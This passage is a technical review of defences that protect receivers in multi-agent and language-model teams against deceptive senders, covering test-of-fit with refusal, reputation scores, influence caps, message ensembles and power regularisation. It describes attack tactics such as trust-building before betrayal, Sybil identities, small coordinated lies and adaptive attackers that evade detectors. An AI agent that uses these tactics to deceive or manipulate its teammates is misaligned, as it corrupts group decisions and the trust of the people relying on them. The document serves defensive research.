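In the running example, a receiver that expects only honest senders and senders that add 0.5 will, by Bayes' rule, become ever more certain that a sender adding 0.2 is honest. If the receiver instead tests the sender's average error against what each type predicts, the average is three standard errors from the 0.5 type's prediction after 100 rounds and three from the honest type's after 225. The receiver then knows that neither type fits, though it still doesn't know what the sender is.

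In the ultimatum game, the receiver runs two tests after every round, and applies both to each type on its list.

The first asks whether the sequence of offers is typical of the type. For a type whose actions don't depend on the past, the receiver can compare frequencies. If *F* is the probability that the type takes some action and *F̂* is the share of rounds in which the sender took it, the sequence passes when, for every action,

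$$|\hat F-F|\le\delta F.$$

This works badly in short games. In 12 rounds, a truly random sender will almost certainly leave at least one of the 11 possible offers unused. *F̂* is zero for that offer, so the sender fails at any δ below 1. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ vary with the round.

Frequencies also ignore order, and a payoff-seeking sender's offers depend on earlier responses. For such cases the receiver uses file compression:

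1. It simulates 200 sequences of offers that the type might have produced up to this point.
2. It compresses each one with gzip, a standard program that shortens files by replacing repeated patterns.
3. It compresses the sender's actual sequence in the same way.
4. The type passes if the actual compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ones.

A long run of identical offers compresses much better than most random sequences, so a deceiver that keeps offering 0.1 stands out. This compression test needs no examples of deception, which a receiver is unlikely to have for an opponent it can't model.

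In the second test, the receiver simulates its total reward against each type and checks that its actual total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. A receiver that accepts every offer from a random sender should collect about 6 units over 12 rounds. With ω = 0.1, the acceptable range is roughly 4.6 to 7.4. A deceiver that always offers 0.1 would give the receiver only 1.2 units, so to pass at the end of the game it has to give at least 4.6, almost four times as much.

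A sender has to pass both tests. A type that fails either one stays off the list for the rest of the game, because senders in the model never change type.

### What the receiver does when nothing fits

The receiver acts on its beliefs as before until it has ruled out every type. Its predictions are then worthless, so it switches to a policy that doesn't use them. The appropriate policy depends on whether the two sides have anything to gain from each other.

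In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the receiver can use minimax, which means picking the action with the least bad worst case. Alon and colleagues demonstrate this in a second game, also with 12 rounds. One player chooses a row and the other a column. Only the row player knows which of two games they are playing, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. The table gives the row player's winnings.

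| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player picks the row with the higher average payoff, which is the top row in game 1 and the bottom row in game 2. A level 0 column player infers the game from this choice and picks the column that gives a payoff of zero. A level 1 row player exploits this inference by playing the bottom row in game 1. The column player then concludes that this is game 2 and picks left, and the row player wins 4.

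A level 2 column player sees through the row player's bluff and picks right, so the row player loses 2 each round. The row player can't model this opponent, so it attributes the odd choices to chance and keeps losing. With the frequency test, it notices that no expected column player would choose this way and switches to minimax. In game 1, that means playing the top row, where the worst result is 0. The column player's best reply is the middle column, and both get 0. Here the defensive policy protects the deceiver, which no longer loses anything.

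Minimax is a poor choice in the ultimatum game because it ignores what both sides could gain from an agreement. In this game, the receiver uses a policy called grim trigger and refuses every offer until the game ends. This hurts both players.

The threat deters the sender only because the sender can predict it. Alon and colleagues assume that the sender knows exactly how the tests work and can simulate them. Suppose eight rounds remain, and the sender expects to keep about half a unit in each. Cutting its next offer from 0.5 to 0.1 gains it 0.4, but if the cut makes the last surviving type fail the tests, the sender loses about 4. It will therefore offer more to stay within the tests' limits. This defence depends on the adversary knowing how it works, which would weaken most other defences.

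The sender also has to believe that the receiver will carry out the threat. After the deception, accepting 0.1 is better for the receiver than getting nothing, so a receiver free to reconsider would be tempted to accept. A receiver that runs a fixed program can commit more convincingly, but the threat still weakens as fewer rounds remain. If the receiver counts its total only after accepting, it cannot punish a low offer in the last round.

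### Gains and false alarms

With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the defence reduced the ratio of the deceiver's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The deceivers still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and raise some of them. Eventually, passing the tests required the deceivers to give up more than they were willing to, so they triggered the refusals. When δ was also 0.3, the sender that was satisfied with 0.1 of each unit reached that point after six rounds.

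The ratio can fall because the deceiver loses more, even if the receiver earns no more, so Alon and colleagues also measured the receiver's earnings over a grid of five values of δ and five of ω. They give the number of simulations per combination as 50 in the text but 20 in the results caption. In the printed algorithm, raising either δ or ω makes the tests stricter, although some passages describe a small ω as strict. The table summarises the receiver's average reward per round.

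| Sender | No defence | Both settings low | Higher settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver content to keep 0.1 | 0.1 | About 0.2 | Above 0.1 in most cases, but down by more than half in some |
| Deceiver that wants at least 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 | Falls towards zero |

The two deceivers respond differently because they have different amounts to give away. A sender content with 0.1 can imitate a random sender for some time, and the receiver shares the benefit. A sender that wants at least half loses money on any offer above 0.5, which a convincing random sender must sometimes make. It soon stops imitating and triggers the refusals, and neither side earns much. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence, and it is for a defender who mainly wants to make deception unprofitable, but a receiver that needs the income is worse off than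 if it had let itself be cheated.

In the preprint, the receiver's reward against deceivers reaches almost 0.5 per round at the best settings. The published version highlights a smaller gain, a doubling from 0.1, which is the safer figure to use.

The losses with random senders come from false alarms. At the lowest settings, the receiver had a substantial chance, below 50%, of wrongly rejecting a truly random sender, and at high settings it was almost certain to do so. The design makes such errors likely. At any single check, a random sender's total falls outside the ω and 1 − ω percentiles with probability 2ω, which is 20% for ω = 0.1 and 60% for ω = 0.3. The compression test adds its own errors, and the receiver runs both tests every round and permanently rejects the sender after one failure.

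The defence is therefore worthwhile only if deceivers are common enough. At low settings, the receiver gains about 0.1 per round against the more accommodating deceiver and loses about 0.1 per round with a random sender. If it meets only these two types, it gains overall only when more than half of the senders are deceivers, which few teams would expect. Fewer false alarms or a milder response would lower that threshold.

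The two tests catch different mistakes. The reward test usually rejected the deceivers first. The compression test mattered more when the limits on reward were loose, and in the early rounds against the deceiver that was content with 0.1. That deceiver offered enough to pass the reward test but repeated its offers. At δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the game was ended by the reward test according to the published version, but by the compression test according to the preprint.

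### When a poor fit is not deception

The defence treats any sender it can't explain as a more sophisticated opponent. In these simulations the receiver knows exactly how every simpler sender behaves, so a mismatch can come only from deeper reasoning or from chance. Outside the simulations, the receiver's model might also be wrong. An honest sender would face the same permanent refusal if it used a different sensor, followed an unfamiliar strategy or made more mistakes than the receiver assumed. The receiver can tune the tests on simulated honest senders to limit false alarms, but without a model of the deceiver it can't calculate how many deceptions those settings would miss.

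Even an unexpectedly generous sender can set off the alarm, because the reward test has an upper limit as well as a lower one. The receiver could drop the upper limit, but the sender may be generous to build up a reputation that it later exploits.

Alon and colleagues suggest two ways to soften the response. The tests could return a degree of fit instead of a yes or no, so that the receiver becomes more careful gradually. If the two sides can talk, the receiver could also warn the sender before starting to refuse. Either change would make false alarms less harmful, but would also deter deceivers less. They have not tested these variants, or deceivers at level 2 and above in the ultimatum game.

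A sender that imitates the random type perfectly fails the tests no more often than a truly random sender does. This does little harm in this game because the imitator has to pay as much as a random sender would. It could do more damage if the amount of money changed from round to round, because it could make its low offers when there was most to divide. The percentages it offered could still look random, so only the reward test could detect it.

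To run the tests, the receiver must also be able to simulate each expected sender hundreds of times, which is easy with two players and 11 possible offers. Alon and colleagues propose applying the idea to language model output, but a message in ordinary language has no short list of alternatives, and an honest agent's next message depends on everything it has read. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon names two open problems: getting the right model of the other agent, and adjusting the depth of reasoning to the opponent and the situation.

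## Comparing and combining the defences

Suppose the receiver in the running example already knows which sender is biased, but can't rely on the bias staying the same and so doesn't subtract it. It can either keep all seven reports or drop the liar's. The mean squared error of an average is its variance plus the square of its bias. For a single round, this gives

$$\text{keep all seven: }\ \frac17+\left(\frac{0.5}{7}\right)^2\approx 0.148,\qquad \text{drop the liar: }\ \frac16\approx 0.167.$$

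Keeping the lying sender is better, because its report still carries information about the true value. A receiver that acts on each round's estimate separately should keep the sender indefinitely, even if certain that the sender is lying.

The answer changes if the receiver averages its estimates over *T* rounds, because only the random error shrinks:

$$\text{keep all seven: }\ \frac{1}{7T}+\frac{1}{196},\qquad \text{drop the liar: }\ \frac{1}{6T}.$$

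Excluding the liar is better when 1/(42*T*) is less than 1/196. This requires *T* > 4.67, or at least five rounds. For a bias of *b*, the condition is *T* > 7/(6*b*²). A liar with a bias of 0.1 is worth excluding only if the average covers at least 117 rounds, but one with a bias above 1.08 is worth excluding even for a single round.

If the receiver knows roughly how large the bias is, giving the liar a reduced weight works better than either option. With a bias of 0.5, the best weight for the liar over *T* rounds is 1/(7 + 1.5*T*), compared with an equal share of 1/7. This weight is 12% for one round, 5% for ten and 0.6% for 100.

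### The cost of a mistake and of a delay

In practice the receiver may drop the wrong sender. The liar then makes up one sixth of the remaining group, and its effect on the average rises from 0.071 to 0.083. If the receiver has probability *p* of having picked the liar, the expected error after dropping one sender is

$$\frac{1}{6T}+(1-p)\left(\frac{0.5}{6}\right)^2.$$

Excluding a suspected sender gives a lower error than keeping everyone only if the receiver is sure enough that the sender is adversarial. It must be about 95% sure when it averages over five rounds, 61% over ten and 44% over 20. Over a very long period, 27% is enough. The threshold is low because losing one honest report out of seven does little harm when everyone reports the same quantity. In a team whose members each see something different, excluding an honest member can remove information that nobody else has.

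Finding the liar also takes about 36 rounds. In a task of 100 rounds, the error of the final average is 0.0065 if the liar is never excluded, 0.0022 if it is excluded after round 36, and 0.0017 if it is excluded from the start. In a task of 40 rounds, excluding the liar after round 36 reduces the error only from 0.0087 to 0.0078.

A receiver that stored the reports can recompute its earlier estimates without the liar's reports, but it can't undo actions it has already taken. A robot that adds up reports of its speed will be about 2.6 units off course by round 36, and excluding the sender doesn't bring it back. Yang and colleagues likewise point out that in language-model teams, lowering trust in an agent limits its future influence, but the false information may already be in shared memory or in a group decision.

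### The defences side by side

| Defence | Information needed | Guarantee | Cost when nobody attacks | Speed | Typical failure | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, message ensemble | A limit on the number of bad messages | A minority of bad messages has limited effect | Loss of rare but true information | Immediate | Small lies that all push the same way | None, since a failed lie costs the sender nothing |
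| Message filter | A model or examples of normal messages | Usually none | Loss of unusual honest messages | Immediate | Lies that resemble honest messages | None |
| Per-sender averaging (momentum) with clipping | Persistent identities and a limit on the share of bad senders | Training error shrinks towards zero with more rounds | Slower response to real changes | Roughly 10 to 100 rounds, depending on memory | Senders that change sides | Little |
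| Reputation score | Persistent identities and later evidence of who was right | Correct classification eventually, if the evidence is independent and right on average | Some false exclusions, little influence for newcomers | About 36 rounds for the lie in the running example | Betrayal after a good record, new names | Yes, if the sender wants to keep its name |
| Type inference | A list of types and a model of each | Accurate predictions eventually, if the true type is on the list and fixed | Computation, and errors if the models are wrong | A few rounds for distinct types, about 38 in the running example | Types that behave alike until the betrayal | Only if the receiver treats bad types worse |
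| Test of fit, then refusal | Accurate simulations of every expected type | None against all deceivers | Frequent false alarms | A few rounds | Honest senders that the receiver has modelled badly | Yes, if the sender can predict the refusal |

Few experiments compare the two approaches directly. The closest is the MiniRep test by Zhang and colleagues, which included seven existing methods. Some weighted all agents equally, while others used reputation. The tasks were competition mathematics, programming and labelling emotions in text. The emotion task was scored on two measures.

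Without an attack, equal-weight voting did best of the seven on three of the four measures. With three malicious agents, a reputation score did best on all four. This fits the calculation above, in which a record of past behaviour is worth using only if it removes enough harm to make up for the honest information lost. But each task used only 100 questions, and some of the differences are small. The reputation scores also relied on a small language model to judge past answers, because the system never saw the correct ones.

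### Resisting everyone or distrusting one sender

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, compare the approaches with a model that sociologists developed for human groups. Each agent repeatedly mixes its starting belief with its neighbours' current beliefs. Let ψ be the weight that an honest agent's final belief gives to others' views, and *w* the share of its attention that goes to the attacker. If all *N* agents can talk to one another and the attacker never changes its mind, the attacker's share of the group's final average belief is

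$$r=\frac1N+\frac{(N-1)\,w\,\psi}{N\,\big(1-\psi(1-w)\big)}.$$

The table applies this formula to example teams. The attacker's own belief makes up 17 percentage points of each figure for teams of six agents and 8 points for teams of twelve.

| Team | ψ | *w* | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, equal attention | 0.8 | 0.20 | 54% |
| Twelve agents, equal attention | 0.8 | 0.09 | 33% |
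| Six agents that resist everyone more | 0.4 | 0.20 | 26% |
| Six agents that pay the attacker less attention | 0.8 | 0.05 | 31% |
| Six agents that do some of both | 0.6 | 0.05 | 22% |

Resisting every sender works even when the attacker is unknown, but it also blocks honest influence. With ψ = 0.4, an honest agent's final belief is 60% its own starting view, so it learns little from better-informed teammates. Adding agents takes more computation. Abedini and colleagues therefore recommend combining moderate resistance with lower trust in particular senders.

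They tested the model on teams of four to eight agents running six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the language model and task. In teams of six, the attacker turned about 33% of honest agents from a right answer to a wrong one when all the agents could talk to each other, and 65% when the attacker was at the centre of a star network, where the others could hear only from it.

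Lowering *w* cannot help in the star network, because the attacker is each agent's only neighbour and so gets all of that agent's attention. The defender would have to add other connections or make agents more resistant. Where agents do have other neighbours, the defender needs a way to set *w*. In Abedini and colleagues' method, the system's owner periodically inserts questions with known answers and bases trust in senders on the results. This works only if senders don't recognise the test questions.

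### Choosing a defence for the setting

On an anonymous channel, the receiver can't keep a record of any sender, so only noise-based defences are available. These defences still need a limit on the share of the messages one attacker can send. If the channel can't provide that limit, the receiver should use the messages only where a wrong one does little harm, or check them against its own observations.

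Tracking senders works best in a stable team with fixed identities. Even then, a small lie may not be worth finding if the task ends after ten rounds or if each round's error matters separately.

On an open platform where identities are easy to create, the receiver first has to stop one attacker from using many names, because this tactic, called a Sybil attack, defeats both voting and reputation. There is little evidence on how defences for language-model teams perform in this setting. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of such teams. Membership was fixed in 42 of them, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents, under a single administrator. None covered the whole sequence of an unknown agent joining, gaining trust and losing access.

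A sender's good record is weak protection in a single high-stakes decision, because the sender may have built it for this occasion. The receiver can check the current message regardless of that record, seek evidence from sources the sender doesn't control, and prefer an action whose outcome is acceptable even if the message is false.

MiniRep includes such a check on the current message. If its detectors flag an answer of average quality, the agent's weight falls by a factor of more than 100,000, however good its reputation. In the tests, the detectors could flag at most three of the ten agents for suspicious answers. This limit matched the number of attackers, which a real defender would have to guess.

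### Removing one attacker from the message ensemble

Identifying some of the bad senders can make a noise-based defence more useful to the other agents. For example, the message ensemble of Sun and colleagues needs more than half of its message subsets to be free of adversarial messages, so it can use larger subsets once the identified senders' messages are excluded.

Their example has 30 agents, so the victim receives 29 messages, of which three are bad. A subset of *k* messages is clean if all three bad messages are among the 29 − *k* left out. The shares of clean subsets for *k* = 5 and *k* = 6 are

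$$\frac{24\times23\times22}{29\times28\times27}\approx 55.4\%,\qquad \frac{23\times22\times21}{29\times28\times27}\approx 48.5\%.$$

The largest permitted size is therefore 5. If the victim removes one bad message, 28 remain, two of them bad. For *k* = 8 and *k* = 9, the shares are now

$$\frac{20\times19}{28\times27}\approx 50.3\%,\qquad \frac{19\times18}{28\times27}\approx 45.2\%.$$

After one correct identification, the agent can read 8 messages at a time instead of 5 without losing the guarantee.

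This works only if the removed message was bad. If the victim removes an honest message, three of the remaining 28 messages are still bad and the permitted subset size stays at 5. If the victim wrongly raises it to 8, only about 35% of the subsets will be clean, and the guarantee no longer holds. A cautious defender could remove suspects but keep the subset size at 5, which gives up the extra information from larger subsets but makes a mistaken removal fairly harmless.

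Sun and colleagues suggest finding bad messages by their effect on the victim's action. The victim computes the action it would take if it read each message alone, then measures how far each action is from the median. In a test with two compromised agents and six honest ones, the compromised agents had larger average deviations over 20 episodes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to be accurate. An attacker that knows about it could send messages that change the action only slightly each time, and an honest agent with unique information would also produce a large deviation.

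### Capping every sender's influence

Reputation lets a receiver give more weight to reliable senders, but those senders can then do more harm if they turn adversarial. The danger depends on how steeply weight rises with reputation. In Zhang and colleagues' version of TrueSkill, a rating system designed for online games, a lead of ten rating points multiplies an agent's weight by 11. Three agents with that lead would easily outvote seven others who agreed on the right answer.

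A cap on each sender's share of the total weight prevents this. If at most *f* senders might betray the receiver, they cannot hold half the weight as long as each one's share is below

$$\frac{1}{2f}.$$

With ten agents and up to three traitors, the limit on each agent's share of the vote is just under 16.7%, compared with an equal share of 10%. The best agents can still count for up to two thirds more than an equal share, and the honest agents outvote the traitors if they all agree. With up to four traitors, the limit falls to 12.5%, so reputation can make little difference.

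When senders report numbers, the receiver must also limit how far each report can be from the rest. Suppose a trusted sender in the running example holds a third of the weight and reports 100, which moves the estimate by about 30. If the receiver treats any report more than 3 from that round's median as exactly 3 away, the same report moves the estimate by only about 1. If the sender also has the same weight as every other sender, the report moves the estimate by about 0.4.

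A cap on each sender's influence requires no evidence about who is lying, so it limits the harm from a first betrayal, before any trust score can be lowered. It also reduces what an adversary can gain by building up trust. However, it also limits the influence of a sender who is right when everyone else is wrong.

Limits on individual senders do little if one attacker controls several of them. MiniRep's limit on agents that run on the same underlying model is a partial answer. If a group has *m* agents and its most influential member has weight *p*, the group's total weight cannot exceed

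$$p\,\big[1+0.15(\sqrt m-1)\big].$$

Three equally weighted agents that share a model together count for at most 1.11 times as much as one of them, and 100 count for at most 2.35 times as much. To apply this cap, the system must know which agents share a model. An attacker can avoid the cap by running each of its agents on a different model, or by registering them as if it did. The cap also reduces the influence of honest agents that happen to share a popular model.

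### Training agents to depend less on messages

The designer can also reduce the harm of a false message by changing how agents learn. Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, define a sender's power over a receiver as the difference between the receiver's expected return now and its expected return if the sender acted against it. They extend an earlier measure of power over actions to include messages, and train receivers to avoid situations in which others hold much power over them.

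In the experiments, the receiver's reward at each step of training becomes

$$r_i(o,m_j,a_i,a_j)+\lambda\, r_i(o,m_j^{\text{adv}},a_i,a_j^{\text{adv}}).$$

Here *o* is what the receiver observes, *m*ⱼ is the sender's message, and *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the two agents' actions. The added term is the reward the receiver would have got if the sender had sent an adversarial message and acted adversarially for one step. The constant λ sets how much this possibility counts.

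Suppose a bold action earns 1 if the message is true and −1 if it is false, while a cautious action earns 0.5 either way. With λ = 0, the receiver prefers the bold action. With λ = 0.75, the bold action scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and the cautious one scores 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875, so the receiver learns to be cautious. Its preference switches at λ = 1/3.

Piazza and colleagues tested the method on two small tasks. In one, a blue agent must coordinate the opening of its door with a red agent, and a third agent tells the blue agent whether the red agent is on its side. Without regularisation, a cooperative team finished in two steps, because the blue agent acted on the message at once. With regularisation at λ = 0.75, the team took three steps, which halved the reward. When the messages were adversarial, the regularised blue agent earned 0.497, against 0.368 for an unregularised one. An agent trained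 with an adversarial messenger from the start earned 0.499.

In the other task, three predators that can see only adjacent cells search a grid of 25 cells for a prey. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Test condition | Ordinary training | With power regularisation (λ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, with messages | 100% | 100% |
| No messages | 84% | 100% |
| Competitive, with messages | 0% | 100% |

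Regularisation did not hurt the predators when they cooperated, probably because the grid was small enough for them to find the prey by searching. In the door task, caution has a clear drawback because it takes an extra step. The method can help only if the receiver has a reasonable alternative to relying on the message. There may be none in a task like the stories, where each witness knows a different part.

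Piazza and colleagues note that the designer must tune λ for each environment, and that training could take a lot of computation if it prepares for coalitions of senders. The method doesn't identify adversarial senders, so it could complement a reputation score by limiting the harm from a trusted sender's first lie.

### Tests against attackers that know the defence

Designs for language-model teams often combine defences. Yang and colleagues reviewed 197 works on the security of these teams and sorted the defences into four groups: control of identity and authority, control of trust and communication links, detection and containment, and control of stored information. They note that one system may use several of these, and warn that blocking one step of an attack doesn't protect the system if the attacker can reach the same result another way.

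Only 16 of the 44 evaluation works in the review test a defence as well as an attack. The review records each attacker's position in the system and what it can affect, but not whether the attacker knows how the defence works. It therefore doesn't establish which combinations of defences have withstood an informed attacker.

Two of the combinations described above have been tested against attackers that adapt in some way. Abedini and colleagues report that their trust-based defence also works against adaptive attackers. Zhang and colleagues test an attack in which malicious agents behave well for 30 tasks, and then MiniRep's current state determines which of them attack. On the programming task, they tested this attack and a simpler one, in which all the malicious agents attack after the same delay, each with four different choices of malicious agents. MiniRep beat the best alternative in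 five of the eight cases, tied in two and lost in one. Where it won, the margin was one to three programs out of 100.

This attacker knows more than a scripted one, but it doesn't search for wrong answers that pass MiniRep's checks. Zhang and colleagues had also trained the detectors on examples of both attacks. The comparison disadvantages MiniRep in one respect, because they chose the attacking agents using MiniRep's state and then used the same plan against every other method.

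Other combinations have less support. Sun and colleagues did not test their ensemble together with removing suspects, and Kumal and colleagues tested DART only against scripted attackers. None of these studies compares a noise-based defence, a defence that tracks senders and a combination of the two by testing each against attackers trained to defeat it.
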